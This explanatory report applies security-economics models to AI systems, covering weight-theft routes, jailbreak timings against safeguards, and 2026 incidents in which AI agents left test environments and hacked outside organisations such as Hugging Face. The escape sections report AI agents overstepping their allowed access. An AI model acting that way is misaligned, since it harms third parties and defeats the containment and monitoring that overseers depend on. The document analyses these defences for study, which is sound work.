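1. The defender owns an asset worth $1 million, which earns 5%, or $50,000, per round. There are 25 possible attacks, each with its own defence.
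2. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The estimates start at $15,000 for the easiest attack and rise in steps of $1,000. The true costs vary randomly around them.
3. The defender chooses which defences to put in place.
4. The attacker, who knows the true costs, picks the cheapest attack that the defender has left open and carries it out if it is profitable. The defender loses $25,000.
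5. The defender sees which attack happened and can block it before the next round.

Böhme and Moore compared a defender who can choose defences only once with one who can add more after every round. The return in the table is what security saves minus its cost, as a percentage of that cost.

| Typical error in the estimates | One choice: defences | Rounds with an attack | Return | Repeated choice: initial defences | Rounds with an attack | Return |
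|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| $4,000 | 0 | 100% | n/a | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| $8,000 | 0 | 100% | n/a | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

Without uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less and ignores the rest. With a typical error of $1,000, a defender that can choose only once adds a twelfth defence as a margin of safety. A defender that can adjust starts with nine and learns from attacks which others it needs. The second defender suffers more attacks but wastes less money on defences that nobody would have tested.

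With an error of $4,000, the defender with one choice does not defend at all. The returns in the table fit a cost of $1,000 for each defence plus $100 for every pair of defences, since security measures can interfere with each other. At those rates, twelve defences would cost $18,600 per round but prevent only about a third of the attacks, saving about $8,600.

British banks had a similar experience with payment cards. When they replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as they had expected. Fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases where nobody checks the card, and losses from those purchases rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began introducing PIN readers for online payments as well. The banks could afford the losses and learned from them where to spend next.

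A simpler calculation shows when waiting is rational. Suppose that one of n suspected weaknesses is exploitable, and the defender can't tell which. Each costs c to fix. An attack costs L per round and continues for T rounds until the defender has repaired the weakness. Fixing everything in advance costs n × c, while waiting costs L × T + c, so waiting is cheaper if

L × T < (n − 1) × c

If 20 suspected weaknesses would each cost $1,000 to fix, waiting is cheaper than fixing them all when the losses before the repair total less than $19,000. Waiting therefore makes sense when there are many suspected weaknesses, fixes are expensive, each loss is small and repairs are quick.

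Waiting stops being sensible if the defender can't survive the first loss. An attack in Böhme and Moore's example takes half of one round's earnings. If it destroyed the whole asset, L would be at least $1 million, and waiting would be cheaper only with more than 1,000 suspected weaknesses. The defender would also have no later round in which to use what the attack revealed, and so would again face a single choice. Blocking all 25 attacks would cost about $55,000 per round, which is more than the asset earns, so a defender who can accept no risk would do better not to run the system.

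Böhme and Moore also point out that the defender in their model counts only its own losses. A company may rationally wait for an attack it can survive, while its customers suffer most of the damage.

A defender can also pay to look for weaknesses before an attacker does. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this option to the iterated model. It treats secure software development as an investment that reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive.

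### HAWK: a weakness found before deployment

Public competitions for new cryptographic methods are an organised search of this kind. In one run by NIST, the US standards agency, researchers try to break the candidates before anyone depends on them. One candidate was HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) intended to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who worked with the model wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

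HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices have the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in a lattice could exploit it, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, which halved the effective key length. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work of an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million.

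The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the original level of security, but HAWK would have lost the efficiency that was its main attraction. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a specialist's blog post, the scheme had had a real chance of becoming a standard.

Comparing two years with 60 hours exaggerates what the model did by itself. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the HAWK designer Leo Ducas says three or four earlier attacks came very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack with a colleague, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Cryptography Engineering describes the attack as a more thorough use of well-known tools.

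Each attempt could build on the last, so the attempts were not independent draws with the same small chance of success. Two years without a successful attack made HAWK look stronger even as researchers were getting closer to breaking it. Another warning appeared in a mailing-list discussion in May, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), which quotes a statement that a better understanding of HAWK's relatively novel security assumptions was a primary challenge for the scheme.

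Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, reports that the team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public posting, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal. This is weak evidence of how fast anyone can repair a cryptographic scheme, because the designers had already known about the attack for weeks and had no users to move to a replacement. If websites and devices had been using HAWK, each would have needed larger keys or a different scheme. An attacker who found the same weakness privately would also have given no warning, because a defender cannot detect failed attempts to work out the mathematics.

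### PHP: a race between attackers and repair

Millions of servers were already running PHP when researchers found its flaws, so the repair took much longer. It went through several stages:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First signs of the problem to a report of a working attack | 2024 to 11 August 2026 | About two years |
| Report to fix | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| Fix to installation on 26% of servers with a known version | 21 October to late October | Almost a week |
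| Fix to installation on 37% of them | 21 October to early November | About two weeks |

*PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, describes the first two stages. In 2024, a developer working through the results of an outside audit noticed a problem with how PHP handled running out of memory. PHP could abandon a piece of data half-built and later treat it as complete, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains. Nobody knew of a way to exploit this, and the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled.

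On 11 August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif reported an attack with the same underlying cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the fix became the top priority. The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, later called the delay a "structural failure", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026).

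The iterated weakest-link model helps explain the original delay. The developers had clearer problems to fix, this fix was expensive, and no attack was known. But most of the possible losses would have fallen on the people who ran and used websites, who had no say in the decision to wait.

A repair can also help attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. The security firm Chainguard accidentally published software containing the fix more than six hours early, and Calif had mistakenly posted a video of its exploit the evening before. Fastly saw the first tool with the flaw's nickname about eight hours after the video. Cloudflare, another company that handles web traffic, recorded thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and later millions.

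Installation was much slower. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that administrators updated about 4.3 million PHP services a day on 22 and 23 October, but the pace then fell sharply. Almost a week after the release, 11.2 million services had the fix and 32.5 million did not. By early November, about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). These figures rely on the version each server reports, which doesn't always show whether the fix is installed.

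The race formula applies here as well. Suppose that successful attacks and repairs each arrive at a constant rate, with an average wait of A for the attack and R for the repair. The attack then comes first with probability

R/(R + A)

If the average repair takes one month and the average successful attack takes ten, attackers breach 9% of servers before the repair. If attackers cut their average time to one month, they breach half.

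The first confirmed success came on 24 October, three days after the fix, on a decoy server with an especially vulnerable setup. Two days later, the security company Dream reported that an attacker had taken over 24 firewalls and a management server by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw. Some attackers therefore had a working method within days, when most servers were still vulnerable. Slow adaptation of the exploits probably did more than quick repair to prevent mass break-ins. That protection may not last, because Hacktron found that leading AI models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours, although the open models it tested could not.

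Installing the fix doesn't finish the repair either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that one variant of the attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without leaving a malicious program behind. In one network affiliated with the US government, the attacker extracted a service password from a firewall management server and then tried passwords on every user account. Stolen passwords, keys and login sessions keep working until someone revokes them, so repair time has to include replacing everything an attacker might have taken.

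## When several parties protect one system

The PHP developers postponed a repair that would mostly have benefited other people. *Economics*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, says that people realised in about 2000 that many security failures come more from wrong incentives than from technical errors. An advanced AI system depends on several parties with their own incentives: the developer's teams, the cloud company that hosts the weights, contractors who label data or run tests, and suppliers of software tools. Each pays for its own precautions, but they all benefit if the system stays secure. A party that leaves the work to the others is free riding, and the chance that the system stays secure anyway depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

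### Who does the work

In Varian's model, party i gets a value v_i if the system works and pays c_i for each unit of its effort x_i. Its expected payoff is

v_i × P(F) − c_i × x_i

where F is the combined effort (the sum, the minimum or the maximum) and P(F) is the chance that the system works. Each extra unit of F raises P by less than the unit before. A party acting alone would stop when one more unit brought in exactly what it cost, so the amount of protection it wants depends on v_i/c_i, its benefit-cost ratio.

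Varian leaves P general, but this example assumes P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). A party acting alone then wants F = ln(v_i/c_i), which gives the system a 1 − c_i/v_i probability of working. Suppose a developer values a working system at 20, a contractor values it at 4, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. The developer wants 3.0 units, for a 95% chance that the system works, and the contractor wants 1.4 units, for a 75% chance.

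In the total-effort case, the developer provides all the effort. Once it has put in 3.0 units, another unit is worth at most 0.2 to the contractor, so the contractor contributes nothing. If the contractor started with 1.4 units, the developer would add just enough to bring the total to 3.0, and the contractor would then cut back.

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort above the other party's is wasted, so each party matches the other up to the level it wants for itself. The parties are in equilibrium if both choose 1.4, but also if both choose 1 or both choose zero, because neither gains by changing its effort alone. The contractor never goes above 1.4, which caps the system at 75% however much the developer has at stake. Both parties prefer the equilibrium at 1.4 to any lower one, so Varian treats it as the likely outcome.

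| Rule | Developer's effort | Contractor's effort | System works | Best level for the two jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.0 | 0 | 95% | 96% |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.4 | 1.4 | 75% | 92% |
| Best shot | 3.0 | 0 | 95% | 96% |

The joint optimum is lower under the weakest-link rule because every improvement requires effort from both parties. Even so, the shortfall from the optimum is 17 percentage points under that rule, compared with 1 percentage point under the total-effort rule.

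Varian describes best shot as equivalent to total effort, which is true here but not always. If the contractor valued the system at 10, it could do all the work itself and reach 90%. The developer would have to duplicate that work to get to 95%, which isn't worth the effort. The contractor working alone is therefore a second equilibrium.

Under total effort, the wrong party may also end up doing the work. A tool supplier can often fix its own code more easily than the developer can work around the flaw, but the developer will still do the work if it has so much more at stake that its benefit-cost ratio is higher.

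Varian also lets one party move first while the other watches. Under total effort, this never raises reliability and can lower it, because a party that would otherwise have done the work can commit to doing nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, it helps because the first mover knows the other will match its effort up to a point, and so chooses the best equilibrium. A developer that visibly puts its safeguards in place before its contractors choose theirs could therefore avoid the worst outcomes, though the 75% cap would remain.

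### Adding more parties

Suppose that each party's cost per unit of effort is a random fraction of the value it puts on the system, with every fraction from 0 to 0.5 equally likely. The party with the lowest fraction sets the level under total effort, and the one with the highest sets it under the weakest-link rule. On average, the system then works with these probabilities:

| Parties | Total effort | Weakest link, best equilibrium |
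|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 92% | 58% |
| 20 | 98% | 52% |

A larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds security cheap and someone who finds it expensive. Under the weakest-link rule, the damage comes from these differences between the parties. If every party had a fraction of 0.1, the best equilibrium would be 90% with two parties or with two hundred, and no planner could improve on it. Adding entry points is a separate problem, because it raises the risk even if everyone makes the same effort.

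Since the least motivated party sets the level, the others may gain by helping it. If the developer gave the contractor tools that halved its cost of effort, the contractor would want 2.1 units and the system would work 87.5% of the time. The developer would be 1.8 better off after paying for its own matching effort, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on the tools. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that when each party knows only its own costs, lower costs for even one party benefit everyone, although sharing technology doesn't help in every case.

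### Liability and standards of care

A court or regulator can also change the incentives. When security depends on the parties' total effort, Varian proposes fining the party with the lowest cost of effort whenever the system fails. The fine equals everyone else's loss, so that party weighs the whole loss against its own costs and chooses the level of effort that is best for the group.

The money can also go to the victims. Under this rule, called strict liability, a party pays for the harm however careful it has been. A victim who expects full compensation has no reason to take precautions. In Varian's model, this isn't a problem under total effort, because the victim wasn't supposed to do any of the work.

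Under the weakest-link rule, the victim's precautions are essential. Suppose the contractor has to pay the developer 20 whenever the system fails. The developer then gets 20 whether or not the system fails, so it stops making any effort. The lowest effort is now zero, and the contractor can't protect the system however hard it tries. Making each party pay for the other's loss doesn't solve the problem either. The developer then stands to lose only the contractor's 4, the contractor stands to lose the developer's 20, and the cap is still 75%.

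A negligence rule works better. The court sets a standard of care, and a party owes damages only if its effort falls below that standard. In the example, the right standard is 2.5 units each, which gives the joint optimum of 92%. If the developer meets the standard, a contractor that does less risks paying for the developer's loss as well as its own, so it does better to comply. Neither party gains by exceeding the standard.

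Varian expects other equilibria to survive under this rule, and values the standard partly because it gives everyone an obvious level to aim for. At least in the example, the standard also removes the worst equilibrium, in which both parties do nothing. Either party would gain by moving up to the standard, because it would then owe nothing and could claim its loss from the other.

This is a reasonable case for minimum security standards wherever each party guards an entry point, as the contractors with the API key did. If the parties instead maintain layers of defense, the best-shot rule applies, and holding them all to the same standard may duplicate a lot of work.

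The model also assumes that someone can check each party's effort and that each party can pay for the losses it owes. In practice, a small contractor may not have the money to cover a large developer's losses. The contractor in the example also ends up 0.4 worse off, while the developer gains 2.2, so a developer may have to pay its contractors to accept a strict standard, and can afford to.

### Free riding and coordination in the laboratory

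Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. They expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for a shirker, and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. Players who submitted sealed decisions at the same time got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal, which fits Varian's finding that moving in turn removes the bad weakest-link equilibria. However, Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt note that the weakest-link confirmation came from two-player games.

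Larger groups did much worse in a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of this research, give the design. In each round, everyone in a group of 14 to 16 people chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned in dollars

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each person earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by free riding on a group that was choosing 7, since dropping to 6 cut that person's earnings to $1.20.

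Yet after the third round, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. Of the 14 pairs who played the same game with a fixed partner, 12 reached 7. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines these results with those of later experiments:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
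| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs explain why group size matters so much. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7, and loses $0.60 if anyone else chooses 1. If those are the only two choices people consider, 7 is worthwhile only when there is a more than 50% chance that all the others choose it. With 95% confidence in each person, that chance is 95% in a pair but 46% in a group of 16, so people in the larger group can be right to choose 1 even when they trust one another a good deal.

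Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also temporarily removed the cost of effort in some sessions. Those groups soon reached the best outcome, but they fell back to the worst one when the cost returned. Defenders' efforts can therefore collapse within a few rounds even if an attacker doesn't improve. The contest models leave out this possible cause of sudden failure.

Experimenters later found ways to prevent the collapse. Weber started with pairs and gradually added people until each group had 12. When newcomers could see the group's record, several groups kept their lowest effort above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group kept it above 1 when newcomers couldn't see the record or when the group began with 12 people.

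Exclusion worked even better in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011). Groups of 8 and 24 played for 30 rounds, and members of some groups could choose whom to interact with. There, people who made high efforts excluded those who didn't, the low contributors raised their effort, and groups of both sizes reached full effort with everyone included. A developer can threaten to exclude a data-labelling firm, but will find it harder to threaten a cloud company that hosts its weights if there are few alternatives.

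Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Riedl and colleagues report almost no stable, fully efficient outcomes in fixed groups of more than seven. The two papers agree about what happens when a large group can't talk and effort is costly, and differ mainly over how typical those conditions are. Companies that protect an AI system can talk, sign contracts and inspect one another's work, so the worst results probably don't carry over to them directly.

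### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in these games knew exactly what each level of effort would achieve, but security teams rarely know how strong a defence has to be. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested the effect of this uncertainty on 580 students in Vienna, split into groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

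Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to contribute at least a threshold amount, either 15 tokens or a random number from 10 to 20 that nobody knew in advance. Under the total-effort rule, the group needed 150 tokens in total, or a random number from 100 to 200. The students played once without communicating and once, in new groups, after everyone had announced a non-binding pledge.

| Rule and threshold | Average chance of success without pledges | With pledges |
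|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Total effort, known | 30% | 60% |
| Total effort, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

With pledges, uncertainty about the threshold cut the weakest-link success rate from 90% to 15%. Average contributions hardly changed, but a few people gave too little for their groups to succeed. Nobody contributed fewer than 10 tokens when the threshold was known, but 5% of students contributed nothing when it was uncertain. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten will include at least one person who contributes nothing. In the experiment, 40% of groups were certain to fail because someone had contributed fewer than 10 tokens.

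Even if the students had contributed exactly as they did with the known threshold, their success rate would have fallen from 90% to about 50%. For example, a group whose members all contribute 15 tokens always meets a known threshold of 15, but meets a random threshold from 10 to 20 only 55% of the time. Changes in behaviour account for the rest of the fall, from about 50% to 15%.

The results for total effort are less certain. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, which had a similar design, uncertainty cut success under that rule from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues think the results may differ because the students in their experiment mostly kept their pledges. There were also only eight to ten groups for each version of the game.

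A published security standard gives everyone a known level to meet, and the experiment suggests this could be valuable. But defenders still don't know what level will stop an attacker. If a rule had required every student to contribute 15 tokens, groups facing the uncertain threshold would have succeeded 55% of the time instead of 15%. Only a rule requiring students to contribute all 20 of their tokens would have guaranteed success.

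### The missing attacker

Apart from one short section in Varian's paper, none of these models or experiments has an attacker who makes choices. The danger is part of P or of the threshold and, like the sea around the islanders' dikes, it doesn't change with what the defenders do.

Varian closes with a model of one defender and one attacker. The defender makes effort x at a cost of c per unit and values a working system at v. The attacker makes effort y at a cost of d per unit and values a failure at w. The system works with probability P(x − y). The defender wants to add effort until v × P′(x − y) = c, and Varian has the attacker add effort until w × P′(x − y) = d. Both equations can hold only if c/v equals d/w. If c/v is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If d/w is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker makes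 enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

This result has a problem. Varian assumes that each extra unit of net defence helps less than the one before, which means that each extra unit of attack does more damage. An attacker may therefore profit from a large attack even when a small one isn't worthwhile. Suppose that v = 20, w = 10 and both costs equal 1 in the earlier formula for P. The defender chooses 3.0 units, which leaves a 5% chance of failure. One unit of attack raises this to about 14%, which is worth 0.9 to the attacker and costs 1. But three units make failure practically certain, which is worth 9.5 and costs 3. The attacker gives up only if it lacks the resources for the larger attack.

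The section also has a single defender, so it doesn't show how a team would share the work under attack. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011), groups of three competed for a prize that one member of each group valued more than the other two did. Under the best-shot rule, those two left most of the work to the member who valued the prize more. Under the weakest-link rule, there was almost no free riding, and all three made similar efforts. That is encouraging for small teams, but each group's opponent was another group trying to win the same prize. Someone attacking an AI system can look for the party that has done the least.

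## Evidence from the security of AI systems

Since 2025, testers, criminals and AI models have attacked real AI defences often enough that some of the theory can be checked against events. The evidence covers the protection of model weights, safeguards against misuse, and the containment of AI agents during tests. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. The defences in all three cases mix entry points with layers, but in different proportions. A developer can also turn a layer into an entry point by switching off the other layers.

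### Model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct routes to the weights, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The routes fall into nine categories, such as running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. The study also estimates how feasible each route is for different classes of attacker. These range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states, according to a page of the same name from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

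A thief needs only one complete route to the weights, so each route is an entry point. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* quotes RAND's researchers as saying that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. If each of the 38 routes independently gave an attacker a 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 32% chance of getting the weights.

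A thief who gets through one of these entrances faces further layers of security, and still has to reach the machines that hold the weights, gain access to the files and get them out. The last step matters most, since almost every digital route ends with moving a very large file. If a limit on outgoing data stopped nine thefts in ten, whichever route the thief used, the overall risk would fall from 32% to 3.2%. To get the same result by strengthening the entrances, the developer would have to cut the risk on each of the 38 routes from 1% to less than 0.1%.

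The study defines five security levels, each meant to protect against a stronger class of attacker than the last. Under the weakest-link rule, a company that meets the fourth level on 37 attack routes but only the second on one other is still exposed to an attacker of the third class who finds that route. But the list of routes and the estimates of their feasibility come from expert judgement, not records of thefts, so they are better evidence of how the defence is structured than of how strong it is.

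RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, and lists 44 routes by which they could be stolen. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect insights, because some fit into a brief conversation or are visible on a screen. But a thief who learns one method out of twenty gains only part of what the company knows, whereas a complete set of weights is a working model. Insights therefore have more entry points and fewer layers of defense than weights, but each breach probably does less damage.

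Outsiders have little evidence of which security level developers have reached. RAND writes only that the measures at the lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing". OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had strengthened its internal security against human attackers and misaligned models, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Outsiders can't determine from such a general statement which of RAND's attackers would fail.

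### Safeguards against misuse

The evidence on safeguards is much better, because testers attack them and report how long the attacks took. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. A universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have.

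The time needed to jailbreak a system had increased, however. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older one, using a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

How much protection those 7 hours provide depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of searching. If the search takes 10 minutes on average, an expert who gives up after an hour succeeds 99.8% of the time. If it takes 7 hours on average, that expert succeeds only 13% of the time, but one who searches for a 40-hour week succeeds 99.7% of the time. (AISI reports one search per system, which may be far from the average.) Since patient testers can be expected to succeed eventually, the time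 they took is more informative than the fact that every system failed.

AISI counted a jailbreak as successful if the model complied, whether or not a novice could have used the answer. Its testers were also experts, and it expects that a novice would need far longer to find a jailbreak. But a novice may not have to search at all if an expert publishes one. Among attackers who share what they find, the best-shot rule applies, and the relevant time is how long the first successful attacker takes.

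Progress was also uneven. AISI found some recent systems vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. This fits the contest models, in which the defender's effort determines the odds. It also means developers can't expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable.

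#### Several layers, one jailbreak

OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, as layers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that the company has placed barriers throughout the chain. OpenAI trains the models to refuse harmful requests. For the two stronger models, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations, and others look for unsafe patterns across many.

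A universal jailbreak exploits a weakness shared by the layers of defense that act within one conversation. Once an attacker has one, those layers amount to a single barrier for every request the jailbreak covers. Checks across conversations can still catch an attacker who returns with more requests.

Cyber safeguards in 2026 followed the same pattern of failure and repair. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The earlier seven-hour figure came from biology, one of the most heavily defended areas, so the shorter time here is not evidence that safeguards had stopped improving.

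OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. This ratio does not show how much still gets through. The new safeguards would block about 90% of such activity if the old ones blocked 9%, but only about 10% if the old ones blocked 1%. OpenAI also acknowledges that stricter blocking gets in the way of legitimate users.

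Finding jailbreaks increasingly depends on computing power. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it fixes and retests whatever it finds.

A single jailbreak can also lead to a whole product being withdrawn. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Amazon discovered one that allowed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. This reportedly prompted the US government to bar non-citizens from using Fable 5 and its sister model on 12 June 2026. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It announced the return of Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the ban, with a new system for detecting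 jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic could at least make that repair, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't repair the copies that users run themselves. AISI found that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and disable any additional monitors. Repairs also don't reliably carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse while it was developing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it released in November, and adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests.

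### Containment of agents in tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public.

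The Commission has since asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales under the EU's AI Act, but the law exempts some research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

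Containment normally has several layers. An agent causes harm outside the test environment only if it acts against its instructions or misunderstands them, no safeguard blocks the action, the environment lets it out, and nobody stops it in time. But people who test for dangerous skills have to remove some of these layers, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Anthropic had left the cyber safeguards off in the tests that led to its three incidents. The test environment, which would have been one layer among several for a public product, had therefore become close to an entry point, where a single failure is enough for a breach.

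AISI had its own incident the same month, while testing an agent with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and AISI reports that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Monitoring was the layer that still worked, but it could only limit what happened next.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly states that the Hugging Face incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole cluster. It monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies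 more on sandboxing and monitoring.

These barriers work as separate layers only if they fail for different reasons, and configuration errors are an obvious shared weakness. One such error contributed to Anthropic's incidents. Another gave the models in an AISI hacking test more access to the simulated network than the designers had intended. AISI had switched the internet off, so the mistake stayed inside the simulation. If the same team configures the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network boundary, it can make the same mistake in all three.

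The number of tests also matters. If an agent escapes once in 100,000 runs, a developer that does a million runs should expect about ten escapes. Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate. Published incidents are those that someone noticed and chose to disclose, so a company that monitors closely may look worse than one that doesn't. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technology, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico.

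### How fast attacking skill has grown

AISI measures hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over without human help. Its trends report found that models in 2025 still struggled with attacks that require success at several stages. A year later, two models took over its hardest range every time.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
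| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial network) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
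| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Progress on The Last Ones looks more gradual when measured by steps completed than by complete attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, an increase of just over a third. The share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to three in ten.

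This is the effect of all-or-nothing scoring described earlier, but the steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been equally hard and independent, a model that averaged 16 steps would have finished about 22% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 would have finished about 46%. Both models finished less often than that, which suggests that a few hard steps stopped most attempts. With ten attempts per model, the shortfall could also be due to chance.

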